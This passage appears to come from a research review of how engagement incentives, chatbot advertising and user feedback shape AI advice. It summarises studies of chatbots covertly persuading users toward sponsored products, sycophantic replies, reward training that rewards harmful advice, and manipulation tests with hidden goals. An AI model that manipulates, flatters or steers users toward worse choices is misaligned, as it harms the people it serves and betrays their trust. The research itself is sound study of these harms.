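Users might correct the system by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what they lose by doing so. A user chooses whether to start on an item, but how long they spend on it depends on impulse. Item *a* holds their attention longer, but item *b* does them more good. An algorithm that maximises engagement favours *a*. To change that, the user has to turn down *a*, giving up its smaller reward now to get more of *b* later.

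When the habits of other users push the algorithm towards *a*, this is worthwhile only for someone who looks ahead more than

*r<sub>b</sub>* / (*r<sub>b</sub>* − *r<sub>a</sub>*)

interactions, where *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>* are the rewards from the two items. If *b* is worth 10 and *a* is worth 8, the user has to plan more than five interactions ahead. If *a* is worth 9, it takes more than ten. Someone less patient goes along with the tempting item, and the algorithm never learns what they would have preferred.

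A button that lets users signal disinterest with a little effort reduces the burden. If *a* holds people twice as long as *b* and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the requirement in the first case falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali applies the same reasoning to therapy chatbots, where constant reassurance may prolong conversations and delay progress. In the model, users know what is good for them, so the burden is probably heavier for people who are unsure.

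### Who sets the target?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out profit, but real companies have to earn money, and whoever pays them has some say over the target.

A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to make its service worth renewing. If it charges a flat fee, longer conversations only add to its costs, but if it charges for each use, they bring in more money. An employer who buys an assistant for its staff may care more about their output than about how the work affects them. An advertiser pays to change what people buy. A company can decide not to act on these incentives.

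The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* (January 2026) cites 2025 estimates that around 5% of users pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once said that a future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy would be dystopian. The company nevertheless announced that it would show labelled adverts below relevant answers. It said that the adverts wouldn't affect the answers, appear in conversations about health or politics, or be shown to users under 18.

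OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT advertising reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days. By October 2026, the adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that they appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

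Adverts are also becoming conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing sponsored agents, which let customers chat with a business's own AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that OpenAI had opened them to businesses outside the United States by late November. In December, OpenAI widened access to dots, an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and can buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* says OpenAI doesn't use information from the assistant to target adverts, but hasn't ruled out placing adverts in it.

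### Sponsored suggestions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when the chatbot itself promotes an advertiser's product. In the study, 2,012 American readers chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models, which gave similar results.

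| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first in a chat had little effect on people's choices, but persuasion raised the share who chose one to about 41 percentage points above chance. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce that share. Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the other books or described them only briefly. Such doubts and brief descriptions predicted that outcome better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary these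 tactics experimentally.

OpenAI's labelled adverts below an answer are closer to the second row than the third. Sponsored agents may be closer to the fourth, since customers know a business is behind the agent but talk to it anyway. The experiment didn't test OpenAI's products, so these comparisons are inferences.

The study also measured steering better than harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average and most people preferred a dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they had.

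Sponsorship does more damage when it favours a worse product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests this with simulated shoppers.

 

A 2026 paper compares a shopping agent that asks neutral questions with one whose questions favour the sponsored product. The slanted questions raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40% to 70%. They led to a worse choice in 12 of 40 cases and a better one in none. All 12 were among the 24 cases where another product suited the shopper better.

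Jiang and colleagues found that many chatbots will promote a worse deal if an operator asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. But advertisers don't always have the worse product. A company whose customers come back can afford to spend more on winning them, which would raise ρ.

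### Do harmed users leave?

A company that harms its users risks losing them, and some evidence suggests that people do respond to harm. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts that mocked advertising in chatbots. Daily downloads of its chatbot, Claude, rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000, and its daily users rose by 11% after the game, according to figures in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. But new Claude users haven't necessarily left ChatGPT, and they may have been responding more to the publicity than to any harm.

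Many people wouldn't notice a reason to leave. In Salvi and colleagues' main persuasion group, only 22% reported any bias, and people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search. Some people objected once the researchers revealed the persuasion, and the share who kept their book fell by about five points. When a product is attractively presented or its advice takes a long time to have an effect, users may find out only after the company has profited for years.

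Even people who judge a service correctly will stay as long as it is slightly better than their alternative. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can therefore use up almost all of the benefit before anyone leaves. The model assumes that people know how long they will stay. Those who underestimate it could keep coming back to a service that makes them worse off.

A better alternative limits how long a company can prolong users' visits. If a rival raises the value of time spent elsewhere from 1 to 1.5 in the example above, the longest visit that users will accept falls from 10 items to 6.7. The rival therefore protects even users who stay, as long as they could switch. Employees may not be able to switch if their employer chose the assistant.

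## Are people better off when they follow AI advice?

In a large British trial, most people said they had followed a chatbot's advice about a personal problem. Two to three weeks later, they were no better off than people who had talked to the same chatbot about their hobbies.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which AISI ran in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant picked a subject (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

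Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem. The model's instructions for these groups differed in whether they emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific practical steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

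| Group | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobbies (control) | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, all eight groups | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, model had no personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, model had personal information | 77.7% |

Emphasising safety or asking for practical steps did not reliably change these rates. Personal information raised them, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 8 percentage points.

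The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and social life, into a single score. If they scaled it in the usual way, one unit is about one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so there was no detectable difference.

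An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also looked for individuals whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse. This was true of about 6–8% of people in each group, including the control group. Without the control group, one could easily have blamed the advice for these cases.

### What the 75.6% measures

The researchers relied on participants to remember and honestly report whether they had followed the advice. The resulting measure is loose, because it counts trying a new board game the same as confronting a manager. In the control group, where people chatted about a hobby, nearly 60% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. They may have been right, since GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too, about 0.4 per exchange.

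The control group received different suggestions about a different subject, so the 16-point gap between the two rates doesn't measure the advice's influence either. Someone who chose to discuss their weight may have been about to start exercising anyway. To measure the influence, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems and no advice.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured choices directly, by comparing how far 400 people's pension portfolios were from an AI recommendation before and after they received it. Someone who started 10 points further from the recommendation than another participant ended about 9 points further away. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the advice, that fraction would be about 7.5%, with a margin of error that includes zero. This isn't directly comparable with a share of people who say they followed advice, and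 investors may be more stubborn than people asking for help, but it is a reason not to assume that 75.6% of people do what a chatbot suggests.

### High stakes and safe advice

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people seemed to follow advice just as readily when the stakes were higher. They had GPT-4o rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main suggestion in each conversation was. More than 60% of participants said they followed even high-stakes advice. Among people with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%.

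The researchers conclude that users don't adjust how much they rely on AI to the possible consequences. The data only partly support this. Users were estimated to follow advice less often when the stakes were higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and very few conversations involved the highest stakes. The researchers also didn't assign the stakes at random, so people may follow advice on serious matters because it is cautious, such as a suggestion to see a doctor.

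The advice was mostly sensible, too. A separate model checked every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged that only 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The trial therefore shows how people respond to an adviser that is usually reasonable, but not whether they would keep following one that had started to give bad advice.

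### Why followers look better off

At the follow-up, the well-being of participants who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than that of participants who didn't. They also rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better.

This pattern also appeared in the hobby group, where the difference in well-being was 0.17. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestions are about. Some people may also tend to give positive answers to every question. A company that looked only at its own users would see the same pattern and might conclude that more compliance makes people happier.

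The advice may have helped some people even though it had no average benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that 16% of people acted because of the advice, and that neither the advice nor the hobby conversation affected anyone else's well-being. An average effect between −0.07 and 0.04 would then mean an effect between −0.44 and 0.25 on that 16%. The trial makes a large effect on the average user unlikely, but it doesn't rule out moderate benefit or harm to a minority who acted because of the advice.

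### Personal information helped

Giving the adviser personal information about the user raised both compliance and well-being. At the follow-up, people whose adviser had this information scored 0.05 higher on well-being than the others, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.08. This counts against the worry that anything that makes people more likely to follow an adviser also makes the adviser worse for them.

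The extra compliance probably doesn't explain the gain in well-being. Only about four more people in every 100 followed the advice when it was personalised. If the whole gain had come from them, each would have had to improve by about 1.2 units, an implausibly large effect for a 20-minute conversation. It is more likely that personalised advice suited people better, including those who would have followed the impersonal version.

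Even so, the personalised groups ended up about as well off as the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think that personal information offset the negative effect of dwelling on a problem without bringing a real improvement. They also note that a commercial chatbot may remember hundreds of conversations, so its effect on compliance could be larger. Its effect on well-being could also be larger, in either direction.

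### Harm in real conversations

A trial with a harm filter can't show what happens when people use a chatbot unsupervised. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered if a conversation makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations that could lead to one of these outcomes:

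- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, Claude confirms a user's theory that the government is watching them.
- **Distorted value judgements:** a user lets Claude decide moral questions, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** a user hands over important decisions, or sends messages that Claude wrote to someone close to them.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated how serious the potential for harm was in each conversation. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

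| What could be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but the researchers point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The last column probably understates the harm, because people who regret acting on advice may never tell the chatbot.

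The overall rates are also a poor guide to personal advice, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The row for actions comes closest to measuring compliance. Most often, Claude wrote complete scripts or made the decision, and the user appeared to follow it without changes. In one group of conversations, people asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more, and Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. A log of accepted suggestions would record this as a long run of successes. Some users who had sent Claude's messages wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

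Anthropic emphasises that these users were active participants, not passive victims of manipulation. They asked Claude what to do, asked it to write for them, and seldom objected to the result. So an adviser can get a lot of compliance without pushing people, and may only have to agree to make their decisions.

The ratings are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, including "none". Someone guessing at random would be within one level more than 60% of the time if all the levels were equally common. The ratings also measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. A doctor has great potential to distort a patient's decisions, but most patients benefit from seeing one.

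### Ratings before and after acting

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so users apparently liked them, at least when they rated them.

Where there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by looking for regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a poor rating. The study also didn't follow the same people from one rating to the next, so the lower share is weak evidence that users changed their minds once they had seen the consequences.

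Distorted beliefs were the exception, as users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Waiting longer before asking for a rating won't solve this problem on its own, because someone who still believes something false a month later will still be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

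Using these higher ratings in training can reward harmful replies. To see whether existing training already encouraged such replies, the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies didn't reduce the share that were disempowering or raise it much, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged such replies nor protected users from them.

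In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025. Claude or the way people used it may have changed. It's also possible that as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people sent fewer complaints about them, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### An adviser that takes your side

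Anthropic's records have no comparison group, so they can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments on one likely cause of harm, an AI that tells people they are in the right.

To test how common this is, they first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

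The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a single reply, which either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering AI changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the AI that didn't flatter them.

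| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant things like apologising or changing their behaviour. The effect was smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. In the imagined conflicts, it made no significant difference whether the reply sounded friendly or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written it. Labelling the advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect people much.

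One possible reason is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, according to an exploratory analysis in this work's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The comparison was between two kinds of adviser, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the flattering AI making people more stubborn and how much from the franker one making them more willing to apologise. The second effect would be good news, since it would mean an AI can help people see their own mistakes.

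The researchers also measured whether people intended to apologise, but not whether they did. In the third experiment, nobody else had judged the conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. An apology they didn't owe wouldn't necessarily have improved their lives. When participants were in the wrong, much of the harm from not apologising would fall on the other person, and a measure of the user's well-being could miss it.

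### Wanting to come back

Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the two experiments in the preprint, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. A company that compared the two versions by approval or by how many people planned to return would choose the one that left users less willing to repair their relationships.

People willing to return after one conversation may not keep returning for months. ChatGPT users soon objected to GPT-4o's flattery, but flattery is harder to recognise when a chatbot supports someone in an argument with a friend.

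The connection between flattery and compliance is less clear. In the AISI trial, people weren't significantly more likely to follow advice from conversations that were more sycophantic overall. In an exploratory analysis of each kind of sycophancy separately, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them or sought their approval, but the model may simply have flattered people who were already keen to act.

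Some of the clearest signs that people can keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it come from conversations in which they treated Claude as a companion. Anthropic found severe emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some dependent users kept coming back even though they had said they intended to act on their own.

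Heavy use doesn't prove that Claude made these people's lives worse. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person seemed to have no working source of human support. Claude may have filled that gap or widened it, and a single transcript can't show which. Signs of actual harm were more common in conversations with stronger attachment, but people already in trouble may be more likely both to become attached and to act on bad advice.

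### What happens over months?

As far as the published accounts show, none of these systems was trained to make users comply. The AISI researchers told GPT-4o to help people with their problems, and Cheng and colleagues set up one chatbot to flatter users and another not to. Their results show how people respond to a given kind of advice, but not what advice a system would learn to give if it were rewarded each time a user accepted a suggestion.

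In experiments by Williams and colleagues, training on ratings taught models to give dangerous advice to simulated users. Participants in the AISI trial followed AI advice at high rates. Together, these results are a reason for concern, but they don't establish that real people would follow a system that gave dangerous advice. People might follow GPT-4o because its suggestions are usually sensible, and stop if the suggestions got worse.

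Duration is just as hard to judge from this evidence. The Claude data cover a year of ratings, but the researchers examined each conversation separately and didn't track individuals, so someone who gradually hands over more of their decisions might look unremarkable in every conversation.

The AISI trial followed individuals, but after only one conversation. Given the uncertainty in its results, it could reliably have detected a difference in well-being of about 0.08. The gap at the follow-up was 0.02, which could easily be chance. If a weekly conversation lowered the score by that much each time, the total after six months would depend on how much of the effect carried over from week to week.

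| Share of the effect that carries over each week | Total fall after 26 weekly conversations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.52 |

The same reasoning applies to benefits. If the effects fade quickly, as the persuasive effects of single conversations mostly did, even a year of slightly bad advice would do little lasting damage to the average user's well-being. But some decisions, such as leaving a job or a marriage on a chatbot's advice, have consequences that last long after the person has forgotten the conversation.

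## How can a system be kept working for the user's welfare?

The most direct remedy is to train the system to benefit users rather than to get its suggestions accepted. Because benefit is hard to measure, developers also need ways to detect harm, and users and governments need ways to respond when developers ignore that harm.

### Asking for ratings after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a method that delays the rating until the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so they used a language model to simulate them:

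1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The simulation reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer compares two such conversations, and training makes replies like those in the better one more likely.

The outcome in step 3 doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so lying no longer gets it a good rating, even if the lie sells the television. Liang and colleagues argue that this method works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's errors.

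They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
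| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

In this experiment, a single fact determined whether the advice was good. Nobody can simulate how a person will feel about leaving a job as reliably as that. Late ratings are also a problem because the advice may have changed the person giving them. In Anthropic's records, people who had acted on a false belief often still rated the conversation highly. Measured outcomes avoid this problem but are available mainly for narrow goals, such as taking medicine or walking more.

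### Giving no credit for changing the user

Another approach is to keep the ordinary reward but remove any credit the system earns by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to do this when the developer can't say which changes would be good. For a recommender, the method works as follows:

1. The developer decides what the system should have no incentive to change, such as the user's tastes.
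2. The developer chooses a default, such as random recommendations, and estimates how the user's tastes would develop under it. A simpler version assumes that they stay as they are.
3. A simulation scores each possible recommendation as if the user's tastes followed that default, whatever the system actually shows.
4. The developer trains the system on this score.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of cookery videos and 40% of gossip videos, but watching one gossip video would raise the rate for gossip to 80%. The system makes two recommendations in a row.

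| Recommendations | Expected clicks, ordinary score | Expected clicks, tastes held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery twice | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gossip twice | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Gossip gets the higher ordinary score because the first video makes the second more attractive. Cookery scores higher when the viewer's tastes are held fixed. If the viewer later develops a taste for gossip elsewhere, the system can respond to it, because each decision starts from the viewer's current tastes.

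Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The method slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Users' interests still changed, because even random recommendations had some effect in that simulation. The method removes the incentive to steer people but doesn't prevent side effects, so it is safe only if those side effects are unlikely to do harm.

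It also depends on a good simulation, because beyond a single step, experiments alone can't separate the reward a system earns by changing the user from the reward it earns in other ways.

Removing an incentive to harm people doesn't create an incentive to help them. In another of the paper's examples, a person blocks the shortest path to an ice cream. An ordinary system learns to push the person into a river. A system trained with the new method takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in, it takes the shortcut. Similarly, an adviser trained this way wouldn't push someone towards an unhealthy habit to get more clicks, but it would get no reward for helping them out of one.

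Carroll and colleagues instead penalised changes in taste. Their simulated recommender was rewarded for suiting users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, all weighted equally. Compared with training for longer-term engagement alone, this raised the content's value, judged by users' original tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell by 30%, to slightly below that of the recommender trained for immediate engagement. A company competing for attention might not accept that drop.

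The researchers calculated those figures as if the developer knew users' tastes. When they instead estimated tastes from past choices, they still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. However, they estimated one unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

### Which changes in a person are legitimate?

All of these methods require someone to decide whether to rely on the judgement the user held before the advice, the one they hold after it, or the one they would have formed without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must go against either what she wanted earlier or what she wants now.

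They compared eight possible targets and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or was too cautious. The table shows five of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Permits any change that leaves the user content |
| The user's at the start | Can stop the user from changing their mind |
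| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user to do better than that |
| Every version of the user, each of whom must prefer the result to having no system | May leave the system with nothing it can do |

Late ratings can fall into the second row, and holding users' tastes at their starting point falls into the third. Training only on immediate rewards doesn't fully solve the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

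Carroll and colleagues also point out that mathematics alone can't settle the question. They describe a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the system turned him into a believer. The same equations could describe someone who dislikes exercise until a coach gets them started, yet most people would object to the first change and welcome the second.

This is a strong objection to any claim that a formula can define welfare, but it doesn't rule out useful protection. As the paper notes, people help one another without a theory of which changes are legitimate. A developer could begin with changes that users have asked for, such as giving up smoking, and forbid the system from pursuing others. That wouldn't resolve cases like Alice's, in which the user withdraws the request.

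### Withholding suggestions from some users

Whatever a system is optimised for, its developer can measure its influence by withholding suggestions from a small random group of users and comparing them with the rest. If the developer also asks both groups how they are doing months later, it can estimate the system's effect on their welfare.

A large company could do this with few users. For groups of different sizes, the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference becomes

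2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>))

where *p* is the share who would act anyway, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the groups. If a service with 10 million users withholds suggestions from 1% of them and *p* is 20%, it can detect an influence of about 0.36 percentage points. For well-being, follow-up answers from 10,000 people in each group would reveal a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly half the smallest effect that AISI's trial of personal advice could reliably detect.

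The company would have to survey everyone it had assigned to either group, including people who had stopped using the service. If harmed users left and were not surveyed, the suggestions would look better than they were. The company would also have to keep the groups separate for months, and people in the group without suggestions might get them from another chatbot in that time.

A shop or a code editor can easily withhold suggestions from a comparison group, but this is harder for a chatbot because someone who asks for advice expects an answer. The comparison group could instead receive facts without a recommendation, or advice from an older version of the model. Each comparison measures a different effect, and neither shows what would have happened if the person had never consulted an AI.

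### Testing for manipulation

Developers can also test a model before releasing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then discussed the topic with the model or read information cards, and gave their opinion again.

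The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use specific manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
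|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The AI changed more | More willingness to sign a petition, but no clear difference in donations |
| Investment | The AI changed more | More people invested their bonus, but no clear difference in requests for a financial adviser |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference |

An automated judge looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two versions were about equally effective in most comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These associations are exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested.

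Developers need to measure both the tactics and their effects, because a count of tactics doesn't show whether they worked, and a change of belief may come from good arguments rather than from the tactics. Results for participants in India differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

The information cards also argued for one side, so the experiment measured how much more persuasive the AI was than the cards, not the AI's total influence. The experiment avoided real harm for ethical reasons, so it can't show how often manipulation would damage someone's life.

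A model that behaves well in one task may behave badly in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six simulated settings, including sales, bargaining and sorting a user's email. It ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Each correlation is imprecise because there were only six models, but the result does not support using one test to certify a model as safe.

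The causes also differed. When a model could gain by misrepresenting facts, as a seller might, how much the truth would hurt its chances mattered most. A tester would therefore learn more by giving the model a defective product to sell than by offering it a larger reward. Instructions and incentives mattered more when the model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that instructions and incentives would also matter more than difficulty in an email task they added later, where a hidden instruction told the model to keep certain messages from the user. Claude almost never withheld them, even when its instructions permitted manipulation.

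Developers could also screen replies while people are using the system. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using language models to classify replies as manipulative or not. This would act directly on the link between prediction and persuasion, but it could also flag many replies that aren't manipulative. The software in Jiang and colleagues' study recognised exploitative replies with 83% accuracy. If 1% of replies were exploitative and the software were equally accurate on exploitative and other replies, only about 5% of the replies it flagged would be exploitative.

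### Limiting the data

Restrictions on data act on the first two links of the loop. A rule could stop a company from training on users' behaviour, or stop an assistant from remembering individuals. The two restrictions have different drawbacks.

Pooling less data may make a system only slightly worse at common requests. On the learning curves described earlier, halving the data raises the reducible error by about 7% if α is 0.1 and 21% if it is 0.28. Performance would suffer more on unusual problems. A modest limit on pooling also gives users only a little protection, because a company would keep most of its ability to predict people.

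Limits on memory could take away the small gain in well-being that personal information brought in AISI's trial. They also can't stop an assistant from exploiting a worry the user mentions in the current conversation.

A narrower rule would let the assistant use someone's history to answer them but bar the company from training the model on their ratings. The company would lose a free source of feedback and have to pay for more human judgements. In return, the model couldn't use those ratings to learn which users reward flattery or bad advice.

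Alternatively, the company could keep the ratings but hide users' profiles from the model during training. This would make it harder for the model to single out the few users who reward harmful replies, but wouldn't reliably prevent it, because in Williams and colleagues' hardest tests the model could partly identify such users from the conversation.

### What users can do

Users who notice a problem can complain or leave, which weakens the last link of the feedback loop. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. They readily spotted false claims of authority, intrusive questions and commercial agendas, but often missed flattery and excessive length or took them for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some people recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or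 entertaining. The sample was small, and participants had a neutral reply for comparison, which real users don't have.

People can also act together to correct an algorithm. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people saw. In the paper's model of when this works, a recommender learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it can miss the tastes of a minority.

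For example, suppose 90 people give a popular book a rating of 1 and ten others give a niche book a rating of 1, with every other rating at 0. For such recommenders, the strength of each pattern here is the square root of the number of people who share it, which is 9.5 for the popular book and 3.2 for the niche one. If the recommender ignores anything weaker than 3.5, it never learns what the ten people like. If 40 fans of the popular book also give the niche book a rating of 0.5, the weaker pattern rises to 3.8 and the recommender includes it, though five fans wouldn't be enough. If too many fans rated the niche book too highly, the recommender might rank it above the popular book for them.

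Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a recommender on records in which 80% of the fans of popular books had added niche books to their lists. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy.

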